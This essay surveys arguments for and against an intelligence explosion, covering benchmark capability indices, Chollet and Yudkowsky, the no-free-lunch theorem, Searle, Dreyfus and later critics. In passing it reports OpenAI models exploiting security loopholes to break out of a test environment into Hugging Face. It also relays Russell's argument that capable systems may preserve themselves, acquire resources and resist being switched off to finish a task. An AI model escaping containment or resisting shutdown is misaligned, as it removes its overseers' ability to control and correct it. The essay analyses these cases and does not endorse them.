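The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent, and a model one unit above scores 88 per cent.

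A computer starts by giving every model the same capability and every benchmark the same difficulty. It then adjusts all these numbers together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The missing scores are less of a problem because the method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models tested on both.

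The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, changes none of the predictions. The percentage difference between two scores therefore doesn't measure how much more capable one model is than another. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which is 15 per cent higher. In the units Ho and colleagues used, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97, and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 46 or 35 per cent higher.

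The index predicts scores well, accounting for an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. A model's results on some tests are therefore a good guide to its results on others, but a single underlying ability needn't be the cause, just as a share index summarizes a stock market without moving any of the prices. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Weighting is also a problem here, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any model.

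In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in models' benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Burnham also found a smaller second factor, "Claudiness", which is high for models that are good at carrying out tasks with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. He considers it slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not also become exceptional at mathematics.

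An intelligence explosion would be easier if improving an AI's ability in one area also improved its abilities in others. An AI that made its successor better at coding would then also make it better at choosing experiments, without extra work. If each ability needed separate work, somebody would have to find the data and computing power to improve the successor's judgement about experiments.

Correlations among models also don't show that people fit on the same scale. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human results to an index of this kind, it warned that a model rated at expert level had matched experts only on particular closed-ended tasks. It planned to add more dimensions, partly to show that models don't exceed experts on all of them.

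### Which claims need a scale

Claims about amounts of intelligence need a scale that nobody has. Examples include Kurzweil's billionfold increase, Chalmers's gains of 10 per cent per generation, and Chalmers's use of the gap between a human and a mouse to define superintelligence. Even for a single ability such as programming, "twice as good" has no meaning until somebody chooses a unit.

"Exponential growth in intelligence" has the same problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The choice of scale can even change the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues compared their index with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. One extra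 unit on the index corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long, so progress that is linear on the index is exponential in task length.

Describing runaway progress in AI research does not require a scale of intelligence, because people can measure that progress in time or money. If one generation of AI takes twelve months to produce a successor that does the same research faster, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three, then progress is accelerating, whatever intelligence is. The claim that a machine could surpass people at every task does not require a scale of intelligence either, because it requires only a comparison on each task.

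A machine far better than us at building AI would not necessarily be far better at running a company or winning an election. Chalmers dealt with this gap by assuming that enough of one ability always brings more of the others. The benchmark correlations give that assumption some support, but they are much weaker evidence about abilities that no benchmark tests.

Without a single scale, there is also no single date on which AI reaches "human level". The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect machines to become humanlike before they become superhuman may be caught off guard. The invented system was already far ahead of the person in coding and mathematics but had poor judgement, and it would not have to resemble a person at any stage.

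## Whether intelligence depends on surroundings and culture

François Chollet, the engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras and later the ARC tests of reasoning, rejected both the idea of a single scale of intelligence and the idea that each ability lies inside a head or a machine. His 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" defended situated intelligence, the view that intelligence belongs to a brain together with its body, surroundings and culture. Chollet concluded that nobody can make an AI arbitrarily intelligent just by tuning its brain, any more than a factory can raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later listed the opposite view, that intelligence is all in the brain, among the fallacies of AI research.

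Chollet was arguing against the idea of a "seed AI", a first program slightly better than people at solving problems, which then designs better programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had coined the term in 1998, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He set out only to show that Chollet's arguments fail, not that an intelligence explosion will happen. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also replied, on his blog Windows on Theory. He had expected to dislike the essay but agreed with parts of it, though not with the title.

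### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet denies that any problem-solver is general. He says an octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human. He thinks the "no free lunch" theorem settles this. In his summary, the theorem states that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems.

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the exact version for search problems in the 1990s. There are *n* places to look, and each holds one of *k* possible values. A "problem" is one way of filling all the places, so there are *k*ⁿ problems. A search procedure chooses where to look next based on what it has found so far, and never looks in the same place twice. If every problem counts equally, any two procedures do equally well on average after the same number of looks, however the values they find are scored. This is because, whatever a procedure has already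 found, the problems that remain possible divide equally among the *k* values of the next place, wherever that place is. Any particular sequence of *m* values therefore turns up in exactly *k*^(*n* − *m*) problems, whichever procedure is used.

Two boxes that may each hold a prize are enough to show it:

| Box A | Box B | Opening A first finds a prize at once | Opening B first finds a prize at once |
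|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | No | No |
| Prize | Empty | Yes | No |
| Empty | Prize | No | Yes |
| Prize | Prize | Yes | Yes |

Each method succeeds in two of the four arrangements. But if A always holds a prize, only the second and fourth rows can occur. In those rows, opening A first succeeds both times, and opening B first succeeds once.

If all four arrangements were equally likely, nobody could learn anything from experience. Looking into A would give no clue about B, which would be as likely to be empty as full whatever A held. The theorem gives every world equal weight, and worlds in which experience is useless far outnumber orderly ones. It therefore has little bearing on how well a person or a machine can do in a world where the past is a guide to the future.

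Yudkowsky makes this point with a coin that may be biased. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the chance of another is still 50 per cent. Laplace's rule assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, which could be anything. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which after a thousand heads is 99.9 per cent. Someone who always answers "73 per cent" will do very well with a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time and badly with most others. Laplace's rule does nearly as well with that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it works for the other coins too. A person is more general still, because she would notice if heads and tails alternated, a pattern Laplace's rule can't detect.

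Chollet is right that every learner relies on assumptions about its world, but some assumptions hold in a very wide range of places. Yudkowsky observes that this is why people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum thread about Chollet's essay, added that a superintelligent machine only has to outperform people in this universe, so its helplessness in a random one is irrelevant.

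### Bodies and upbringing

Chollet doubts that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in the body of an octopus, because it comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes in a moving head. He also cites children who grew up in the wild and could never learn a language afterwards, though he admits that the evidence is scarce.

Yudkowsky compares these children's development with that of the part of the brain that handles vision, which develops badly if a child grows up without light. Nobody concludes from this that light contains the instructions for seeing. Genes can rely on anything that every generation encounters, and every generation of children has encountered other people. The children's fate therefore shows that a human brain needs company to develop, but not how much of the resulting intelligence comes from that company. On the octopus, he points out that people didn't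 evolve to fly aeroplanes either, yet manage it with controls and some practice.

He also applies Chollet's conclusion to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is also one piece of a larger system, and that didn't stop humans from being much more intelligent than chimpanzees. People have raised chimpanzees at home, in the same surroundings as human children, but none grew up able to converse like a human adult. A child without culture and a chimpanzee with it both fall far short of an ordinary adult, so a human brain and human culture are both necessary for ordinary adult intelligence.

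Chollet's argument then depends on how the brain and its surroundings combine to produce achievement. If their contributions multiply, a person with no culture achieves nothing, but doubling the brain's contribution still doubles achievement. If the weaker of the two sets the limit, a better brain adds nothing once the surroundings are the weaker one. Chollet needs something like the second case to be true, but the evidence from feral children is consistent with both.

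### What very clever people achieve

People with exceptionally high IQs are better evidence for Chollet's view. He argues that if brains decided how much a person could do, these people would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they don't. Barak agrees that intelligence alone rarely explains how individuals have changed history. He mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose adult life was obscure.

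Yudkowsky first quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who answered Chollet with "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" The examples are fair, although none of the three took over the world. More usefully, Yudkowsky then argues that Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, and can't have contained much machinery that other brains lack. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes and half the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal in a species, and people differ only in the details. So we can't infer the limits of intelligence from the cleverest human, any more than we could infer from the cleverest chimpanzee that nobody will ever build a rocket.

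This shows that Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow, but not how much a far better mind would achieve, and events since then give him some support. *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, yet most people's lives remain basically the same. Some commentators blame slow institutions, while others suspect that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns. If institutions are to blame, then surroundings limit what intelligence can achieve, as Chollet thought.

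AI research is less exposed to slow institutions than medicine or house-building, since much of it takes place on computers, but it still depends on its surroundings. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science for its article *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system can't keep improving itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

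### One brain and many machines

Chollet argues that most human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never have seen writing. He says no individual could build a superhuman AI, though civilization as a whole may eventually do so. In his view, that AI would be no more able than any of us to build an AI greater than itself.

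That answer doesn't follow from the rest of Chollet's argument. He gives a reason to think that one brain can't do it alone, but none to think that many machines can't do it together by sharing what they learn, which is how he thinks people got as far as they have. Human brains have changed little in 10,000 years, so on his own account civilization became vastly better at solving problems without better brains. A civilization of machines might do the same even if no single machine ever designed its successor. Barak says that simulating a larger population of merely average people at higher speed would accelerate scientific discovery.

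Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that a single system can outdo a civilization. He cites the program AlphaGo Zero, which started without any of the human games of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days it was far better than any human, despite the vast knowledge of the game that human players had accumulated. He also recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters.

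Both examples support Yudkowsky's case less than they seem to. A Go program can apply the rules to determine who won as soon as a game ends, whereas someone testing a new way of training AI may wait weeks for a result that is hard to judge. And if thousands of cooperating players lost to one man, thousands of cooperating machines might also waste most of their effort. Yudkowsky attributes the players' weakness to the slowness of human speech, which machines could avoid. He still expects some waste, and guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster.

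Chollet also replies that the loop is nothing new. Tools have long helped people build better tools, and he sees no reason for better brains to change the character of the process. AI researcher John Thickstun of Cornell University makes a similar point about his field in CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). He says that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, and that attempts to make AI improve AI have brought minor gains without big creative leaps. In *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 post, an OpenAI employee giving only his own views also calls the use of AI to improve AI a longstanding practice. He wants people to distinguish it from letting AI control the development of its successors.

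A feedback loop that has run for a long time can still speed up, though. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear weapon, in which neutrons release more neutrons. This is an ordinary feedback loop, except that it finishes before anyone nearby can react. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute and opposes the whole effort, told CityNews that the AI loop gets faster as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people. Chollet's history of tools can't rule that out, because people did all the thinking in it.

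### Whether science advances in a straight line

Chollet also argues that self-improving systems are common but in practice improve at a steady pace or level off, because each improvement turns some other part of the system into a bottleneck. He made the same point in an interview clip, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he also called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". His main example is science, where effort has grown exponentially, yet he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Researchers need longer training as knowledge accumulates, and each works in a narrower field.

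Barak disputes Chollet's description of recent science. He thinks science has been accelerating because people use its results as tools for further work. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Yudkowsky largely accepts Chollet's description but blames bureaucracy, and adds that every new human has to start learning from scratch, whereas people can copy a program. He cites the output of the world economy as evidence against the general claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially.

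Nobody has a unit of scientific progress, so it is hard to say who is right about science, and calling its progress "linear" is as doubtful as calling the growth of intelligence "exponential". Economic output has a unit, but it doesn't measure discovery because it also grows with the number of workers and machines. Chollet's general claim is certainly too strong, because one of his own examples of a self-improving system, personal investing, can grow exponentially. Money that earns 5 per cent a year doubles about every 14 years.

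Even if Chollet is right that scientific progress is linear, it could still be fast. Suppose that every doubling of research effort produces the same amount of progress. If effort doubles every 20 years, a century brings five of these gains. If machines allowed effort to double every year, progress would still be linear, but a century would bring a hundred. Chollet's observation counts against an explosion in the strict sense, in which the rate of progress keeps rising, but it is much weaker evidence that people would have time to adjust.

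### Machines that inherit human culture

Chollet wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". He expected an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, to do no better than a smart person. Today's AI systems are in neither position, because they are trained on an enormous part of what people have written, use tools and run in thousands of copies at once.

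If culture makes people intelligent, we should expect it to contribute to machine intelligence too. Wiltsche and Archer draw roughly this conclusion in *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, arguing that language, mathematics and code let the structures of thought exist outside the organisms that produced them, and that AI continues this process. (Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft.) Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* similarly argues that writing, mathematics and computers leave people's abilities "functionally unbounded" in practice. On this reading, the view that intelligence depends on surroundings and culture helps explain why language models work at all.

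AI models still depend heavily on people. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 10 trillion is 50,000 times as much. For each new skill, such as polishing a document or drafting a securities filing, developers also pay at least hundreds of human experts to produce examples and grading rules. As long as models need this help, people remain part of the self-improvement loop and can slow it down, the kind of bottleneck Chollet had in mind. The dependence is probably weakest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers and a model can generate much of its own practice.

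The newsletter essay *Intelligence Is Not Fungible* argues that a teacher can't transfer intelligence to a student, and that a new member can acquire an organization's intelligence only by taking part. This is true of people, but a developer can copy a model's weights exactly, and every copy has whatever skill the original had.

The objection has more force against what a copy learns while in use. A model's weights don't change during use, so one copy's discovery reaches the others only if the copy writes it down where they can read it, or if developers use it to train the next model. Whatever the copy can't put into words may be lost, as often happens between people. Even Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that present models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

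Running many copies of an AI can still make up for each one learning slowly. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave AI agents an unsolved problem, broadly whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it in more than 800 combined hours. If the researchers put in 40 hours each, the agents spent ten times as long, so the result doesn't show that agents accomplish more per hour than people. But a company can buy more agent hours much more easily than it can hire researchers. People chose the problem, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could choose a good one.

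### What Chollet says now

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* recounts. He has since added that this efficiency has a maximum. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a post, apparently from spring 2026, in which Chollet says that increasing intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work achieves little. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to that point and can get most of machines' advantages in speed and memory from tools.

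Chollet's commercial plans are harder to reconcile with the 2017 essay. The Decoder reports that he thinks simply making models larger has reached its limits, and that the field is moving towards systems that adapt to new problems by themselves. His company, Ndea, is trying to build such a system. According to Summify's machine-written summary of a podcast interview, Ndea prioritizes recursive self-improvement and aims to remove people from the loop of continuous improvement. He also reportedly said in the interview that AGI could arrive as early as 2030. If the summary is accurate, Chollet has changed his mind about whether an AI could design better AI without us, or at least thinks it likely enough to found a company on. He still seems to reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, since a machine that improves itself towards a ceiling will slow down as it gets close.

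Towell objects that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees human intelligence is poor at problems our ancestors never faced. This repeats Chollet's mistake, since a theorem about the average over all possible problems can't show that humans are weak at any real one. Towell's example of protein folding is much better. Biologists with supercomputers tried for decades to predict the shapes of proteins, which depend on a great many parts affecting one another at once, and the AI system AlphaFold succeeded. A person can store 500 variables in a notebook but still can't consider them all at once.

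The ceiling limits only how much a system can learn from a given amount of experience, and language models learn far less than people do from the same amount. They have still found proofs before mathematicians did, because developers could give them far more text and computing power than any person could use in a lifetime. So even if people are nearly the best learners possible, machines could far surpass us without ever learning as efficiently as we do.

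## Whether superhuman performance needs understanding, consciousness or goals

Machines that far outperform people might still have no minds. Some critics think this refutes the idea of a singularity, because something that doesn't understand or want anything can't be a superior intelligence. Others claim that a machine without a mind could never perform that well.

### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the classic argument that computers don't understand. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters in the book to find which ones to send back. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle says a computer is in the same position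 because it also handles symbols by their shape alone. He concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole room may understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand English although none of its cells does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand a word of Chinese. His opponents doubt that the man could tell whether the system he was running understood Chinese.

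In *Will AI Succeed?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Rapaport (2022) questions Searle's account of what brains have that computers lack. Searle says brains have "causal powers" that come from their biology, and he describes these as the powers that can produce perception, understanding, learning and the like. Rapaport finds this unhelpful because it amounts to saying that the powers that produce thought are the ones that produce thought.

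Searle also relied on the intuition that a simulated brain made of old beer cans, levers and windmills would have no mind, however well it behaved. Leibniz had a similar intuition in 1714, when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. But a visitor to an equally enlarged brain would find only cells exchanging chemicals and electrical signals, so if the intuition showed that machines can't think, it would also show that brains can't.

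The singularity doesn't depend on whether Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the people outside asked how to design a better AI, they would get a good design, and they could build it whether or not anyone inside had understood the question.

Searle also objected that a simulation isn't the real thing, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. That is true of storms, but Rapaport points out that a program that writes music in the style of Bach isn't just simulating composition, because it produces real music, whether or not the music is any good. AI research is more like composing than like a storm, because it produces code, data and designs that work or fail regardless of what went on inside their maker.

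### Searle on the machines people fear

Searle applied his view to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his October 2014 review, "What Your Computer Can't Know". He argued that a machine could set out to destroy us only if it had a real motive, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers aren't conscious. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Levine summarizes the argument in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, writing that computers are dangerous only in the way that fires and nuclear reactions are, because people can misuse them.

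Searle made the same argument about chess. In his view, a player has to be conscious of playing, so IBM's program Deep Blue had not literally played chess against Garry Kasparov, let alone beaten him. One can use the word "play" in this way, but doing so doesn't change the fact that Kasparov lost.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) replies that Searle was attacking a claim Bostrom hadn't made. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. He was worried about a system that is extremely good at predicting the effects of actions and choosing those that bring about a set result. Such a system might treat people as obstacles or raw materials without hating anyone.

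Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, said his concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. If the objective that people give a machine leaves out some of the quantities an outcome depends on, the machine will often push those quantities to extremes when doing so improves its score even slightly. A delivery program that scored routes only on speed, for example, would send a van through a school playground if that were faster, without any dislike of children.

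MIRI also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because its automated trading code was defective. Although the case shows that software can do harm without malice, it is a poor example of superintelligence because the software was fast but unintelligent. MIRI accepts that a planner that handled the whole world as well as Deep Blue handled a chessboard would have to work very differently than Deep Blue did, and whether anyone can build one is a separate question.

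MIRI concedes that nobody can rule out that matching human planning requires consciousness, because nobody knows what consciousness does in people. If it does something that nothing else can, there will be a limit to what machines without it can achieve. That would be a serious problem for believers in the singularity, but Searle's thought experiment gives no reason to expect such a limit, since the room performs perfectly without any consciousness of Chinese. Critics who expect one should name some tasks that unconscious machines will fail at, so that people can test the prediction.

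### Four things a machine might lack

Critics who say that machines have no minds may be denying them any of four things:

- Consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it feels like to be the system.
- Understanding is grasping what words, symbols or situations mean.
- Having goals can mean wanting something for oneself, or merely acting in ways that reliably bring about a particular result.
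- Competence is getting good results across a range of conditions.

Performance, understanding, consciousness and goals often occur separately. A newborn baby is conscious but can do very little. A retired surgeon with shaking hands understands an operation she can no longer perform. A chess program acts in ways that bring about checkmate, although it presumably has no desire to win.

Daniel Dennett, whom Rapaport discusses at length, argued that competence can be built from parts that understand nothing. To be a perfect computing machine, he wrote, "it is not requisite to know what arithmetic is". He also described how a programmer does this. She divides a task such as answering questions in English among several subsystems, then divides each subsystem's task among simpler ones, and continues until each part only has to pick the larger of two numbers. Together the parts answer the questions,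 though none of them understands English.

Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, so a machine with no experiences at all could start an intelligence explosion. The other predictions that people call the singularity need different things:

| Prediction | Consciousness | Understanding | Goals | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | Not needed | As much as the research requires | A target, which people can supply | At AI research |
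| A future nobody can foresee | Not needed | Not needed as such | Not needed as such | Enough to change the world very quickly |
| Merger through implants | The person must keep it | The person must keep it | The person's own | Enough to add to the brain's abilities |
| Uploading | Essential | Essential | The person's own | At least the person's own |

Understanding is the hardest of the four to classify because people use the word in different senses. Sometimes they mean an ability that shows in performance, such as applying an idea correctly to a new case. AI research needs this ability, and tests can reveal whether a machine has it. Searle means something a machine could lack even if all its answers were right. If that is possible, lacking it can't make the answers worse, so self-improvement doesn't need it.

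Searle's objection is most damaging to uploading, the proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer. If he is right, a program copied from somebody's grandmother could talk and joke exactly as she did but would have no experiences, so she would not have survived. Chalmers defended uploading in his 2010 paper by imagining that surgeons replace brain cells one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. If consciousness required biology, it would have to vanish at a single replacement or fade while the patient kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Even if he is right, copying a person without destroying the original produces two people, and only one of them can be the original. So the claim that people could survive by uploading also requires an answer about personal identity, while the prediction of an intelligence explosion doesn't.

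Merging through implants faces the same problem if it goes far enough. Kurzweil expects much of our thinking to happen in the cloud, and at some point more of the person would be there than in the brain.

Erik Larson, a computer scientist who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treats these predictions as one. In an interview covered in Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won’t Happen*, he said believers assume that "once you get smart enough, you also become alive". He replied that no one can beat a calculator at arithmetic, yet a calculator has no feelings about how people treat it. This is a good answer to Skynet, and to Vinge's suggestion that computer networks might "wake up". It doesn't answer Good's argument, which requires a machine that is good at designing machines, whether or not it is alive.

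Larson also says the singularity depends on believing that people are machines. Chalmers's argument from brain simulation relies on a similar assumption, but machine learning doesn't.

### Whose goals they are

Riemer and Peter's reply to Altman, which appears in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), is a recent version of the objection about goals. They accept that models help to improve AI systems by generating training data and by writing code. But a model never edits its own weights as it runs, they say, and every improvement belongs to a process that people started. (Bostrom, in The Week, compares present AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".)

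Riemer and Peter add that these models have no goals of their own. Even in an agent, the goal is stored outside the model, and a program has to feed it back in at every step. Without that program and the prompt, the model does nothing. Human goals come from needing to eat, sleep and belong, whereas a model has no body, no needs and "no stake in anything".

Riemer and Peter blame "anthropomorphic seduction" for the belief that machines are becoming conscious. Because the systems talk like us, people assume there is a mind behind the words. They apply this to the break-in at Hugging Face. On their reading, OpenAI's models were only working through a test of hacking ability, which they did by exploiting security loopholes, and their own sealed environment happened to have one. Riemer and Peter therefore see the incident as a gross security failure at OpenAI, and argue that talk of an agent "going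 rogue" makes the technology sound grander and excuses the company.

They are right to blame the company, which should be able to contain the hacking software it tests, whatever the software is like inside. But the intrusion can be both a security failure and a sign of dangerous competence. By their own account, people gave the models a test, and the models found a way to solve it that those people had not intended. Russell had warned of this pattern. He expected capable systems to preserve themselves and acquire resources because doing so would help them succeed at the tasks people give them. A system could behave this way without having any needs of its own.

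Storing the goal outside the model also makes little difference. A man with severe amnesia can carry out a plan if he keeps it in a notebook and reads it every morning. The man and his notebook pursue the plan together, and a model and its loop can do the same.

A company could start self-improvement by giving its agents the goal of producing a better model. As Riemer and Peter say, people would have started the process, but that doesn't limit how quickly it could go afterwards. Their point matters more for whether people could stop it, because a machine with no wish to survive has one less reason to resist. Russell argues that an unfinished task might give it another reason, since it couldn't finish the task if someone switched it off.

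### Skill that doesn't follow rules

Searle accepts that the machine could perform perfectly but denies that it would understand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's objection is more relevant to the singularity because he denied that the machine would perform well. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI programs consisted of explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus thought this approach could never produce expertise because experts don't work from rules. A learner may change gear at set speeds, but an experienced driver does it by the feel of the car and would struggle to explain how. On this view, a computer programmed with rules collected from experts would never perform better than a beginner.

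Dreyfus and his brother Stuart tested the idea on the chess master Julio Kaplan, as they recount in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Kaplan played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one a second. The addition should have left him little attention for working through rules or calculating moves, yet he more than held his own. The test involved only one player, but most people who can drive and talk at the same time will recognize the effect.

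Rapaport thinks Dreyfus may have been right about the programs of his day. But with machine learning, nobody has to write down the rules. A neural network learns patterns from examples, and its programmers usually can't say which patterns it uses. Rapaport argues that these networks behave in much the way that Dreyfus thought necessary for intelligence and impossible for computers.

Dreyfus was objecting to rules about the skill itself, such as rules for changing gears or playing chess. A defender of Dreyfus might object that a neural network still follows rules, since every step is exact arithmetic, but those are only rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Brain cells may well obey exact physical laws too, and Dreyfus didn't think that made a chess master a rule-follower.

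Dreyfus also thought that skill depends on having a body and caring how things turn out. Riemer and Peter make a similar argument about needs. Their argument may explain why people bother to learn a skill, but a developer can train a network by adjusting its weights whenever it does badly, even if the network doesn't care about the result.

### Explanatory guesses

Larson's book makes a more specific claim about what machines can't do, based on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. Induction generalizes from cases. Abduction guesses at an explanation that would make a surprising fact unsurprising. Larson argues that machine learning is induction, that ordinary common sense depends on abduction, and that nobody knows how to program abduction.

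Suppose someone sees a wet street and considers two explanations, rain and a street-cleaning lorry, which they think equally likely beforehand. If rain would leave the street looking like this 80 per cent of the time and the lorry 40 per cent of the time, the probability of rain is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67 per cent. The calculation is easy, but if the real cause was a burst water main, comparing rain with the lorry will not reveal it. Someone has to think of the water main, which is difficult because the list of possible explanations is endless.

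Larson is right that probability theory doesn't supply the hypotheses. But "nobody knows how to program it" is a weaker objection than it used to be. Nobody could write down rules for recognizing a face either, and networks learned to do it from examples. Language models' training text is full of people guessing at causes, in detective stories, medical reports and arguments about why a program crashed. When a program crashes, a coding agent can suggest a cause, change the code and run it again to test the suggestion. One can say that this isn't real abduction, but that returns to Searle's question, and the answer doesn't affect whether the repaired program works.

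Much of AI research consists of guesses like these, about why a training run failed or what might make the next one better. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment came close to a solution, so at least some of their guesses must have been useful. Larson's objection is more plausible for ideas that resemble nothing in the training data. If AI research depends on a steady supply of such ideas, a lack of them could hold back an intelligence explosion. A critic would then have to show how often research needs them, which is a question about research more than about minds.

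### Brains as complex systems

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer can capture a mind, because of the kind of physical system a brain is. Rapaport discusses a draft of their book, which they then called *There Will Be No Singularity* and later published as *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Their argument, as he presents it, runs roughly as follows:

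1. Human intelligence comes from the brain, which is a living organism and a complex system.
2. In a complex system, the parts change through their interactions, and the interactions change along with the parts. Living things also store energy and have a strong drive to survive and reproduce.
3. Nobody can model such a system accurately enough for sound technical use.
4. So nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

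Rapaport sees no reason why intelligence should require storing energy or reproducing. He adds that the lack of a way to model complex systems today doesn't mean there will never be one. The textbook writers whom Landgrebe and Smith cite on the subject are more optimistic, and say that "complex systems are algorithmic".

The step from 3 to 4 is also doubtful, because predicting a system is different from building something that behaves in a similar way. For example, one can generate a sequence by starting with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replacing it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Two sequences that start a millionth apart typically have nothing in common after about 20 steps, because the gap roughly doubles each time. Someone who knows the starting number only approximately therefore can't predict the sequence for long, but can easily produce others of the same kind with a calculator.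 This shows that a system can be unpredictable and still be possible to imitate. It doesn't show that anyone can imitate a brain, which is far more complicated and has a "formula" that keeps changing.

Premise 3 would be a serious obstacle to uploading, which needs an accurate copy of a particular person's brain. It would be much less of an obstacle to a machine that designs chips or writes code, which can use any method that works. Rapaport similarly says that even if human intelligence is not computable, some other kind that comes close to it may be.

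### A claimed proof of impossibility

Rapaport thinks only a mathematical proof could convincingly show that a computer can't think. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that making one by learning from data is "intractable", meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish it. For example, for a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

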